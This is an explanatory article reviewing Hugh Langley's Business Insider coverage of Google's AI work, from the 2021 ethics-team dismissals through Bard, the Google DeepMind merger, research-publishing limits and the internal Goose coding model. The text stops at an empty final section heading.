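# Hugh Langley's Business Insider reporting on Google DeepMind and Google's AI race

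## Langley's beat and the AI ethics disputes at Google, to 2022

Hugh Langley is a technology journalist who covers Google and its parent company, Alphabet, for the American news site Business Insider. His reporting on Google's work in artificial intelligence (AI) runs from the staff disputes of early 2021, through the company's response to the chatbot ChatGPT, to the change of leadership in 2026. Much of it relies on internal documents and unnamed employees.

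Langley was previously news editor of TechRadar, a consumer technology site. TechRadar's *Hugh Langley* also lists work for Wareable, The Ambient, Gizmodo, The Telegraph and the British edition of WIRED, among others. It gives his current job as correspondent covering Google and Alphabet, while Prowly's *Hugh Langley*, an entry in a media database, lists him as "Senior Tech Reporter". The titles may come from different years. By January 2021 he was writing about Google for Business Insider, which was called Insider for part of this period.

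Langley reports on AI and does not appear to have argued publicly for any view on its risks. He does judge Google as a business, and in one of the recent articles that Prowly lists, he gives five reasons why the company "has never looked stronger". That judgement concerns Google's position in a commercial race and doesn't imply a view on how dangerous the technology is.

### Google's AI research before 2023

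Until April 2023 Alphabet had two large AI research groups. Google Brain was part of Google's own research division and worked mainly in California. DeepMind was a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 and that operated apart from Google under the Alphabet umbrella. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, dated its launch to 2010 in a note to staff that Google DeepMind later published. DeepMind was the more famous of the two, largely because of AlphaGo, a program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. On the Google side, as Fortune (2023) reported, Jeff Dean led the work on AI and research. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, stood above both Dean and the ethics researchers in the disputes of 2021. Alphabet merged the two groups in 2023 as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. (Hassabis has since given up that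 post to become chairman, and Dean is leaving to start a company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).)

The ethics disputes took place in Dean's organisation. DeepMind had no part in them, although the two groups now share a name.

### How the stories are sourced

A typical Langley story combines an internal document, such as a memo, with accounts from several unnamed employees and a reply from Google's press office. He finds some of his sources by asking readers to contact him. He ended Business Insider's *Google fires top AI ethicist 2 months after co-leader's ousting*, from February 2021, by inviting current and former Google employees to reach him through the encrypted messaging app Signal or by encrypted email, and told them not to use a work device. One employee quoted in that article asked for anonymity because Google had not authorised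 staff to speak to the press.

A reader can check the public parts of such a story. Google's statements go to many outlets at once, tweets and executive appointments are on the record, and later events confirm or refute a report of what the company planned. But an outsider cannot tell whether the employees were well placed to know what they described, or how many of their colleagues would have disagreed. With a leaked memo, the reader depends on Langley's choice of which lines to quote. Discontented employees are probably also overrepresented, since a contented employee has little reason to write to a reporter on Signal.

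When two news outlets each cite an unnamed person inside Google, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the source may be the same person. Agreement counts for more when the reports contain different details that fit together, or when Google confirms the central fact and disputes only its meaning, as it did with the most important of Langley's 2021 stories.

### The owner's lawsuit against Google

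Business Insider belongs to the German publisher Axel Springer, which is suing Google. The site discloses this in a notice on its Google coverage, and has also added the notice to articles published before the suit. On 28 February 2024, Axel Springer and 31 other media groups sued Google for €2.1 billion ($2.3 billion) over losses they attribute to its conduct in advertising technology, the software websites use to sell advertising space (Claims Journal, 2024). They filed in the district court of Amsterdam, which Fortune (2024) describes as a major European destination for antitrust damages claims. Google called the suit "speculative and opportunistic" in a statement carried by Search Engine Land, and promised to fight it.

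No ruling in the case appears to have been published. In 2026 Press Gazette still listed it among publishers' claims without an outcome (and put it at €2.3 billion, probably the dollar figure with the wrong sign). In a similar case in June 2026, the Paris commercial court ordered Google to pay about €107 million to Prisma Media, Le Figaro and Les Echos Le Parisien, according to *Three French Publishers Secure Damages from Google in Anticompetitive Adtech Case* (2026), an announcement by Orrick, the law firm that represented them. The same month, more than 20 other European publishers filed a separate claim in Amsterdam for over €640 million. They rely on the European Union's 2025 decision to fine Google €2.95 billion for abusing its power in the adtech market, according to Crofts's *Google targeted in new Dutch damage claim over adtech markets* (2026). The complaint is that Google favoured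 its own advertising exchange, AdX. If AdX could win an auction by bidding a penny more than the best outside offer, publishers would earn less for their space than in a fair contest.

The Paris award makes the Axel Springer claim look less speculative than Google suggested, though it does not bind a Dutch court. The suit matters to Langley's readers because his employer's owner stands to gain a large sum at the expense of the company he covers. However, it concerns advertising and began three years after the ethics articles. An older dispute is more of a concern, since Axel Springer had long fought Google over payment for news snippets in search results. There is no evidence that either dispute shaped what Langley wrote. The best available test is to compare his articles on the 2021 ethics disputes with those of competitors under different ownership, since many other technology publications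 covered the same events.

### Timnit Gebru's exit and the new union

Google set up its Ethical AI team in 2017 to study the moral implications of its own technology. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the team, which Google held up as a shining example for three years, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. In December 2020, Gebru left after a fight with managers over a research paper about large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Mitchell was a co-author.

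The paper raised ethical concerns about a kind of system that Google both built and hoped to profit from. Fortune (2020) described Google's commercial interest. A company training its own language model must rent a lot of computing time, and Google is one of the firms that rents it out. Training BERT, a Google model, cost about $7,000 on Google's cloud by one estimate, while Sam Altman, the head of the rival laboratory OpenAI, had implied that its GPT-3 cost many millions. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, considered such models the most important development in AI at the time. Google nevertheless held back from releasing a chatbot because it feared damage to its reputation.

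Fortune (2021) summarised Gebru's account that Google fired her after she questioned its treatment of Black employees during the dispute over the paper. Google insisted that she had resigned, because it treated an email in which she set conditions for staying as a resignation. VentureBeat reported as fact that Google had fired her, while Langley wrote in February that she "said she had been fired", which leaves the question open.

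On 4 January 2021, a month after Gebru left, employees announced the Alphabet Workers Union. In *Google employees unionize, escalating tension with management*, Eidelson (2021) described this as following years of confrontation between staff and managers. Langley's 12 January article covered the union and the mistrust inside the company.

Gebru's case was only one of the causes of the union, which Michigan Public (2021) traced to 2018, when 20,000 Google workers around the world walked out over the handling of sexual harassment claims. Employees later objected to the sale of technology to the military and to US border agents, and accounts of unequal treatment of women and people of colour spread widely after Gebru's exit. Chris Benner, a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, thought that all of this had helped create the conditions for the union. Median pay at Google was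 around $200,000, and one employee described the aim as making sure that the work was put to good use. Unions do not usually organise around such an aim, and it explains why a dispute over a research paper could matter to people who had never read it.

### The investigation of Margaret Mitchell

A week after that article, Google locked Mitchell out of her corporate account. Langley covered the investigation that followed, but Axios reported the news early. Its article, *Scoop* (2021), cited a source who said that Mitchell had been running automated scripts through her own messages to look for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. Google told VentureBeat that its security system had automatically locked an account after detecting that it had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several accounts outside the company. Google did not name Mitchell in the statement and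 described its investigation as standard procedure.

Gebru replied on Twitter that Google had frozen her own account in the same way before it fired her. She implied that this lockout was also a step towards dismissal, and a dismissal did follow. She could not show that the security alert was a pretext.

The two accounts of what Mitchell did are compatible. A person collecting evidence of how managers treated a colleague could easily copy thousands of messages, and those messages would contain other people's private information. Langley's later description has elements of both accounts. He wrote that Google had blocked Mitchell's access for downloading and sharing emails related to Gebru's departure. Moving the files outside the company is the part that most workplaces would consider a breach, and the public has only Google's word that she did it.

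### Mitchell's dismissal

On Friday 19 February 2021 Mitchell wrote "I'm fired" on Twitter, and Google confirmed the firing to Langley the same day. A Google spokesperson said that a review had found several violations of the company's code of conduct and security policy, including the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". VentureBeat and The National printed the same statement. Google also said that investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action, according to *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Standard. But the statement did not name any document or recipient, and Google controlled the review process.

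Mitchell did not answer the charge in detail that day. Langley had only her two-word tweet to report, and Mitchell declined to comment to VentureBeat. Shortly before the investigation, she had sent Google an email calling the firing of Gebru a "really, really, really terrible decision". The closest thing to a rebuttal in Langley's article came from Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist on the team who had worked closely with both women and supported them. Hanna accused Google of "running a smear campaign" against them. Google declined to comment on the remark when Reuters asked.

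Langley added a small detail to the story. An unnamed employee told him that Mitchell and her team had learned of the dismissal at the same time. A Reuters source said more: Zoubin Ghahramani, a research director, and a company lawyer had informed the team at a meeting called at short notice, and gave little explanation. The two accounts are consistent, but they could have come from the same employee.

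His article was fair to Google on the facts. He set out the company's accusation at length and credited Axios with first reporting that Google had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit and announced new policies on diversity and staff retention. The headline was less accurate in calling the ethics team "headless". The loss of both scientists who led the team was serious, but the article noted that Google had put Marian Croak, an engineering vice president, in charge of all its research on responsible AI the day before.

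Google handled the timing badly. On the day it dismissed Mitchell, staff received an acknowledgement from Dean that the company should have treated Gebru's case "with more sensitivity". Fortune, citing Bloomberg, described an email from Pichai that included Dean's words, while VentureBeat described an apology from Dean. Employees who read it would have learned within hours that the team's second leader was gone too.

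None of this settles whether Google punished Mitchell for the files, for defending Gebru, or for both. She may have broken rules that Google would have enforced against anyone, or Google may have looked for a violation because she had become a nuisance. The way to tell would be to see how Google treated other employees who moved a similar amount of data, but neither Google nor the reporters offered that comparison.

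Langley predicted in the article that the dismissal would "further rankle many employees". The most senior employee to leave was Samy Bengio, a research manager who had overseen the ethics group until the controversy. He resigned on 6 April 2021. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) obtained his email to staff and reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that he was leaving to pursue other opportunities. His resignation fits Langley's prediction, although he may have left for a better job.

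## Bard and the response to ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, the type of system discussed in Gebru's disputed paper. It gained more than a million users within five days, according to a CMSWire timeline. The New York Times reported that some managers at Google declared a "code red" because they feared for the company's search business.

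Google already had a comparable system, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which it had demonstrated on stage but never released. At a staff meeting in December, one of the most popular questions was whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Dean replied that Google ran much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving "more conservatively", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

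Google soon gave up its caution and, on 6 February 2023, announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. A day later, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In Google's promotion for Bard, a sample answer wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Fortune (2023) explained that a ground-based telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004, and that James Webb did not launch until 2021.

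Reports differ on how far Alphabet's shares fell on 8 February. Maxwell and Langley (2023), in *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs*, wrote that the stock dropped nearly 9%, while Neowin's *Google employees reportedly roast the company's "rushed" launch of Bard* put the loss at over 7%. The shares were down nearly 9% "at one point", according to Reuters (2023), but closed 7.7% lower, according to the news agency's market report by Valetkevitch (2023). So Maxwell and Langley gave the day's low as if it were the final loss. Bard's telescope error probably doesn't account for all of the 7.7%, since a Google event in Paris that day had disappointed investors and the Nasdaq lost 1.7%.

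### The testing memo

On Wednesday 15 February, Pichai emailed all employees asking them to spend two to four hours that week helping to improve Bard. Business Insider reviewed the email and took it as a sign of how urgently Google wanted to win the next generation of search. Pichai called the moment "uncomfortably exciting" and told staff that the most important thing was to build a great product and develop it responsibly.

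The number of hours was the new detail. A week earlier, CNBC had seen another email in which Pichai promised to enlist "every Googler" in a company-wide "dogfood", as Slashdot quoted it, meaning a test by employees before a product's public release. The testing began on the Tuesday, and by the time of the second email thousands of people inside and outside Google were already testing Bard.

They were judging its answers for quality, safety and "groundedness". CMSWire quoted Pichai's full phrase, "groundedness in real-world information", which refers to whether an answer rests on sources or the model has made it up. The telescope answer shows why groundedness needs a separate check, since it was clear and harmless but wrong.

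A language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a false sentence can be just as likely as a true one. Testers can correct this in two ways. If a tester rewrites a bad answer, engineers can train the model further on the question and the new answer, which makes similar answers more likely in future. A thumbs-down provides less information because it marks an answer as bad without supplying a good one. But developers can use many such ratings to train a second model that scores answers, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. Neither leak revealed how Google combined these methods for Bard.

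CNBC gave a better account of the work. It obtained an email sent the same day by Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of search, with a link to instructions for rewriting answers. Google told staff in the instructions that "Bard learns best by example". It asked them to write in the first person and in a polite, neutral tone, to avoid stereotypes, and never to describe Bard as a person or imply that it had emotions. If an answer was hateful or offered legal, medical or financial advice, they were to give it a thumbs-down and leave the rewriting to the Bard team. Raghavan also hoped the testing would show how much traffic the system could handle. He offered contributors a badge for their internal profiles, and promised the ten most productive rewriters in his own organisation a session with him and the people working on Bard.

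Other sites changed Business Insider's story as they retold it. Neowin and TechRadar's *Google CEO enlists entire company to chat up Bard AI* both wrote that Pichai wanted two to four hours "a day", and BGR's *Google CEO Wants Bard Tests Of Up To 4 Hours From Employees* wrote "two to four hours of their day". All three cited a Gizmodo article as well as Business Insider, so the error may have started with Gizmodo. Two to four hours in a week is 5 to 10% of a normal working week, while the same amount every day would be a quarter to a half of everyone's working time. TechRadar also wrote that Google was "effectively forcing" employees to take time out of their schedules, although it quoted Pichai as saying he would "appreciate" the help.

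Google didn't dispute the email. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that feedback from employees and outside testers was important in getting Bard ready, but would not discuss the details. The best confirmation came on 21 March, in a memo from Pichai thanking the 80,000 employees who had taken part. CNBC published the memo in full. BGR put the workforce at over 170,000, so fewer than half of the staff had responded to an appeal sent to all of them. This suggests the appeal was a voluntary request rather than a daily duty.

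### Jokes about the layoffs

Google had begun laying off about 12,000 people shortly before Pichai asked its remaining employees to help with Bard. In late February, Langley and his colleague Thomas Maxwell reported that employees were asking Bard about the layoffs and sharing its answers on internal message boards.

One employee asked Bard to imagine that a company had laid off 12,000 people and its chief executive had then sent staff a cheerful email asking them to play with a chatbot. Bard answered that the request was inappropriate "at this time". Another asked whether Google should fire people by email with no thank you or goodbye, and Bard firmly said no. Asked for a joke about the layoffs, Bard replied that it was afraid it "wouldn't have a job tomorrow".

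Maxwell and Langley also wrote that Google wanted staff to flag answers suggesting medical or financial advice, where a mistake could do real damage, and that Bard was not supposed to sound too human. This matches the instructions CNBC had seen. Several of the jokes showed Bard breaking those rules, since a neutral chatbot should not judge a chief executive's manners and one without human-like experiences should not worry about its job. The employees who mocked the exercise were therefore, perhaps without meaning to, doing the testing Pichai had asked for.

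The exchanges are good evidence that some people at Google were angry about the layoffs and resented the extra work, but it's harder to say how many felt this way. Maxwell and Langley did not say how many employees had posted such messages, and people share jokes on a message board because they are funny, so the sharpest ones spread the most. Bard's answers add nothing to the evidence, because employees asked it leading questions, such as whether it is fine to fire people without a goodbye.

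Other reports suggest that the discontent went beyond a few jokers. Neowin, citing CNBC, quoted a post on Google's internal meme forum that called both the Bard launch and the layoffs "rushed, botched, and myopic". The company-wide meeting in early March is a better gauge, because employees there rate one another's questions. Several of the top-rated questions were about what Bard was for. According to CNBC, one employee asked Pichai for uses other than search, given that Google had asked staff to rewrite answers with factual information. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the head of Bard had to explain that the product was "not search". Two weeks earlier, Business Insider had called Bard a chatbot "for search", which was a fair reading of Google's own announcement.

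Google unveiled Bard a day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. Maxwell and Langley mistakenly wrote that Bard came shortly after Microsoft's presentation, and that this made Google's announcement look rushed. Google may still have hurried to get ahead of Microsoft's event, but it was not reacting to what Microsoft had shown.

### The public launch

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, starting with people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list. Google's announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), called it "an early experiment". Langley published a first look at the chatbot and its disclaimers that month. According to Engadget's *Google Bard AI hands-on*, a notice on arrival warned users that "Bard will not always get it right", and a line under the text box added that it might display "inaccurate or offensive information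 that doesn't represent Google's views".

On Bard's first day, Pichai wrote to staff that "things will go wrong". That same day, Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher in Hong Kong, asked Bard which side it would take in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google over digital advertising. According to Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*, the reply sided with the government and expressed hope that the court would order Google to break up its monopoly. A Google spokesperson said that Bard should not endorse a particular viewpoint on subjective topics. Testers had spent five weeks trying to train Bard not to do this.

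### The researchers who left

Two days after the launch, Business Insider published an article about researchers who had written Google's most important AI papers and since left the company. It last updated the article on 13 July. The central example is "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the T in ChatGPT. This design lets a model weigh all the words of a passage against one another at once. By July all eight authors had left or were about to leave. Llion Jones was the last, as Bloomberg first reported.

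The article's explanation is that Google was slow to turn research into products. Former employees of its research division told Business Insider that the company had kept LaMDA from the public because it feared a public-relations nightmare if the chatbot said something harmful. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two LaMDA researchers, then left in frustration and founded Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. Business Insider credited The Wall Street Journal with that story and added that other former researchers had described the same frustration. One of them said another reason to leave was that a startup offered more ownership of the work and perhaps more impact.

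The list of names supports this explanation only in part. It fits De Freitas and Shazeer, and probably Romal Thoppilan and Alicia Jin, who worked on LaMDA and joined them at Character.AI. It can't explain why Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2015 or why Illia Polosukhin left in 2017, because LaMDA did not exist yet. Jakob Uszkoreit went into drug design, and Colin Raffel took a university post. Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, who had used AI to design chips, joined the AI company Anthropic in 2022 after a bitter dispute in which Google fired a manager for trying to discredit their work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, went on leave from the lab in 2019 over allegations that he bullied staff. He later moved to Google, then left to start his own company.

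The article also has no comparison group. Authors of famous papers receive more offers than anyone else in the field, and a list of people who left doesn't show how many equally good researchers stayed or joined. Pichai responded that Google was still hiring top people, and Jacob Devlin, who led the work on the BERT model, did come back after a short spell at OpenAI. The article is a good record of where people went, but it is dated. Shazeer later returned to Google and left again in 2026, the year Ashish Vaswani, another Transformer author, moved to Nvidia, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

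### Why Google held LaMDA back

The fullest account of the decision is the Journal's investigation by Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner, which Fox Business ran in full as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. De Freitas had started the chatbot as a side project called Meena. Around 2020, his team asked to release it in a limited form, and Google's leadership refused. After Shazeer joined and the project became LaMDA, the two men pushed Google to give outside researchers access, add the chatbot to Google Assistant and, later, demonstrate it publicly. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not allow the public demonstration. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release, and they left in late 2021.

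Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the Meena chatbot until 2020, said on the record that Google's leaders rejected its release because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The concern was reasonable, since Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into supporting Hitler, and tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. A Google spokesman told the Journal that a research prototype is a long way from a product that people can safely use every day. Suleyman saw less of a gap and later said that LaMDA "was ChatGPT before ChatGPT", as Kelly reported for ITPro, though he was running Microsoft's AI business by then.

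The case for reputation as the main reason is stronger, partly because Dean named it in December 2022. He mentioned factual errors, bias and toxicity in the same answer, and concerns about safety and reputation overlap, since a harmful remark by a chatbot is also embarrassing. An episode from 2022 helps to separate them. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May conference but dropped the plan when his claim that the model was sentient caused controversy inside the company. If Lemoine is right, controversy over a claim that Google considered baseless was enough to stop a release, which is hard to explain by safety concerns. However, Google had fired him, and he is the only source for the story.

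Of the possible reasons Google kept LaMDA off the market, protecting search revenue has the least direct evidence. The Journal's sources said that executives were wary of the risks to Google's reputation and to its search advertising business, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. The risk to advertising could be that a scandal would drive away users and advertisers, or that a good chatbot would replace the results pages on which Google sells ads. Maxwell and Langley made the second argument in their article on the layoffs, adding that a chatbot's answers cost more to produce than ordinary search results, but they cited nobody at Google for it. The motive is plausible, but no document or named executive has confirmed that it was why Google held LaMDA back.

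The timing of Bard also suggests that safety was not the only reason Google had held back its chatbot. Google told the Journal that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, so the 2023 model was presumably better than the one its leaders had turned down. But the company also said it wanted to get Bard to testers, even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about the technology. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, admitted that Bard had not been "really ready" for a product, and in April workers told Bloomberg that Google was making compromises on misinformation and other harms to catch up, according to Fortune. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google lost little by keeping its chatbot in the laboratory to avoid a scandal. After that, waiting risked leaving the market to Microsoft and OpenAI, and Google accepted errors that it had earlier given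 as a reason to wait.

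## Google DeepMind, secrecy and the first Gemini models, 2023 to 2024

On 20 April 2023, a month after Google opened Bard to the public, Pichai announced that the company's two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, would merge into a single unit, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Dean became Google's chief scientist, serving both the new unit and Google Research, the division that Brain was leaving. He would also lead the most important technical projects. Pichai and Hassabis described the first of these in *Google DeepMind* as "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", which became Gemini. Multimodal models work with several kinds of data, such as text, images, audio and video.

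The two groups had worked in different ways. Researchers' own interests had shaped Brain, while DeepMind had "a singular, top-down focus", in the words of the Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023). In a note to staff that Google DeepMind published, Hassabis wrote that the work now demanded greater speed and a simpler way of making decisions. His appointments gave DeepMind the upper hand. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a colleague from the lab's early days, was to lead a new scientific board. Zoubin Ghahramani, one of the two people who had told the ethics team about Mitchell's dismissal, would report to him. (Kavukcuoglu succeeded Hassabis as head of the unit in August 2026, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.)

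Pichai called Dean's new role "elevated". But Alba and Love (2023), in *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, cited two people who said that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be right. Dean reported directly to Pichai and kept a say in the direction of all Google's AI research, but he gave up control of the Brain researchers to Hassabis.

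Research on responsible AI, the field of Gebru and Mitchell's old team, stayed in Google Research under James Manyika. As a result, many of the people who studied the harms of Google's models had a different boss from the people who built them.

The merger also ended DeepMind's long separation from the rest of the company. A Business Insider profile of Hassabis describes DeepMind's earlier, failed bid for independence, which Sebastian Mallaby also covers in a 2026 biography of Hassabis. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby's book suggests that belonging to Google gave DeepMind access to the kind of cash that OpenAI and Anthropic still had to raise. The integration had begun before April. In February, Alphabet had said it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the ventures with less immediate impact, and would treat its expenses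 as corporate costs.

Langley (2024), in *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose'*, later wrote that the company had merged the two groups "to build Gemini", and that the model was named after the twin teams. This is a fair simplification, although Google had described Gemini as the new unit's first project, not its whole purpose. Google launched the first Gemini models less than eight months after the merger. In *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 note to staff, Pichai said the merger had helped speed up their development. This is plausible, but the merger's effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which would probably have made Google hurry anyway.

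### Limits on publishing research

In May 2023, Langley and Maxwell reported that Google's leaders had told staff to be more strategic about the research they published. This was a large change for a company whose AI researchers worked much like academics. Dean had encouraged them to publish freely, and they had put out nearly 500 papers since 2019.

The Washington Post's article appeared within days of theirs and had more detail. Citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, it reported that Dean had announced the change in February at a quarterly meeting of the research division. He said Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products, because OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

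The two reports are consistent, but the Post gave a date, a named executive and a specific rule, while "more strategic" could mean anything from a short delay to a ban. The same employees may have spoken to both outlets, but Google streamed the meeting live to its researchers, so many people could have contradicted a false account. Google's reply to the Post did not dispute the account, including the limits on papers. Brian Gabriel, a spokesperson, described the company's review process for AI products and said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

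Some researchers had noticed the change before February. Those working on language models had found approval harder to get after the "code red" of December 2022, and one former researcher described repeated, intense reviews with senior staff. Others first heard of the restrictions from Dean.

The case for secrecy is based largely on the Transformer, a design that Google published and OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Brian Kihoon Lee, a Brain researcher laid off in January, explained the reasoning in a blog post that April. Publishing helps the whole field grow, which is enough for a company that leads it. In what Lee called "wartime mode", the company also has to consider how fast its competitors' share is growing. Google then has reason not to publish a paper that would help it a little and OpenAI a lot, even though both would benefit.

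Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had left Google in 2022, also thought competition had changed the company. He told the Post that before ChatGPT, Google had been unwilling to "undermine their existing revenue streams and business models", rather than cautious. His remark supports the view that Google held LaMDA back partly to protect its search revenue. However, he was speaking about Google in general, and he had launched a rival chatbot that week.

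Secrecy also hurts researchers. A scientist who must wait for a product before publishing may see a rival publish the same idea first and take the credit. Many had joined Google on the promise that they could take part in the wider scientific discussion, and according to the Post, a further group left because of the restrictions. Their departures weaken the commercial case for the policy, because people who leave take much of their knowledge with them.

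Not everyone at Google objected. Employees watching Dean's announcement responded with cheerful emoji, and one who attended said that OpenAI "was beating us at our own game". Some employees had left earlier because they were frustrated that Google was too slow to put its research into products. A rule that tied papers to products may have appealed to others who shared that frustration.

The harm to outsiders is harder to measure. They can only check research they can read, and some employees feared that managers would use the new approvals to suppress controversial papers like the one Gebru and Mitchell had written in 2020. Managers had fought over that paper without any such rule. A commercial test gives them another reason to reject a paper, even if they find no fault with the research. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a senior research scientist, resigned in February 2023 over what he considered a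 lack of transparency about AI ethics. Some of his colleagues had little faith in the internal scores Google used to decide whether a product was ready. They thought it would serve the public better if Google documented its training data or let outside experts examine the model.

The limits remained two years later, and by then covered the merged unit that Hassabis ran. In spring 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher said. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quoted a former colleague from the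 same report, who said that the company now "cares more about product" and less about publishing results for the public good.

On paper, a six-month embargo is looser than the rule Dean announced, because it has a fixed end. Researchers also told the Financial Times that the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. That claim is more worrying than a delay, which slows other scientists' work, because if a company publishes only the comparisons its models win, even a careful reader will overrate them.

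Researchers also said that Google DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Competition alone can't easily explain that, since such a paper would have embarrassed a rival. Both claims come from unnamed people, and a researcher may attribute a paper's rejection to strategy when the reviewer simply thought the science was weak. But the embargo and the layers of approval match what the Post described in 2023, which makes the general picture convincing.

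DeepMind's protein-folding system, AlphaFold2, is an example of what openness can achieve. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used it, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for it in 2024.

### The Gemini launch and its embarrassments

Google launched Gemini on 6 December 2023 and promised better factual accuracy, the Associated Press reported (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s Gemini AI launches to the public*). A demonstration video seemed to show the model talking with a person in real time, but Google had used still images and written prompts, as The Decoder explained. A Google executive insisted to Robison (2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*) that the video was "completely real" apart from some shortening. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people because some were "inaccurate or even offensive" (Raghavan, 2024,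 *Gemini image generation got it wrong*). That May, AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google's search results, included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Langley does not appear to have broken news on any of these episodes. Bloomberg and The Information reported that employees had criticised the video internally. Semafor first reported Pichai's memo on the image failure, according to The Star's *Google CEO blasts ‘unacceptable’ Gemini image generation failure* (2024). Pichai told staff in the memo that "we got it wrong" and promised structural changes and a better launch process.

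### Goose, a model for Google's employees

On 15 February 2024, Langley broke the news that Google had built an internal language model called Goose to help its employees write code. Internal documents he reviewed described it as a "descendant of Gemini". Google did not respond to his request for comment, so the article relies on the documents alone.

One of them described Goose as trained on "the sum total of 25 years of engineering expertise at Google". That sounds like a sales pitch, and Langley did not report which data the phrase referred to. The training material probably included Google's code and technical documents, because Goose could answer questions about Google's own technologies and write code for its internal systems. A model trained only on public text would know little about these. Employees could also ask Goose in ordinary language to change existing code.

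Goose had a context window of 28,000 tokens, meaning it could take that much text into account at once. A token is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one, and 28,000 tokens make roughly 21,000 words of English. Code uses up tokens quickly because symbols and indentation also count. If a line takes about ten tokens, Goose could consider nearly 3,000 lines at a time.

The documents presented this context window as a particular strength for software development. It could hold several files, but Langley noted that a coding project can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Someone would have to choose which parts of a project that large to show the model. On the day the article appeared, Google announced Gemini 1.5, which had a window of up to a million tokens, about 35 times as large.

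Some employees seemed to have access to Goose, but Langley could not tell whether all its features worked. According to one document, Google planned to make it the first general-purpose language model approved for coding inside the company. This suggests that Google had been cautious about using such models on its own code, even while it sold AI to others. Microsoft had already given its Copilot assistant to internal teams. The documents also credited Goose to "Google Brain" and "DeepMind" as if they were still separate, so at least some parts of the company were evidently still using the old names after the merger.

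Langley connected Goose to Google's efforts to cut costs. The company had cut thousands of jobs over the previous 13 months, and its finance chief, Ruth Porat, had told analysts that Google would slow the growth of its expenses, partly by using AI to streamline operations. According to one document, Google wanted to use AI at every step of developing a product, and Goose was part of that. Langley drew the connection to cost-cutting himself. It is reasonable, but he wrote only that internal AI "could be" a key factor in the savings, and none of the passages he quoted mentions job cuts.

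Business Insider's newsletter *Google's new AI-powered wingman highlights the challenges of using a tool* (2024) was less restrained. It credited Langley with the discovery and suggested that workers ask themselves, "Am I training my replacement?" For Google's position, Langley's article quoted a remark that Philipp Schindler, the company's chief business officer, had made about layoffs in advertising sales: "We're not restructuring because AI is taking away any jobs". This is also believable for past layoffs of engineers, since a coding tool that was still being introduced can hardly have caused a year of layoffs. Schindler's remark did not cover what would happen to engineers' jobs once such tools worked well.

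## Researchers, AI-written code and the change of leadership, 2025 to 2026

Schindler's remark addressed a fear that Google would need fewer people. But the company was trying not to lose its AI researchers in London, and by 2025 it was paying some of them not to work for anyone else.

### Noncompetes in London

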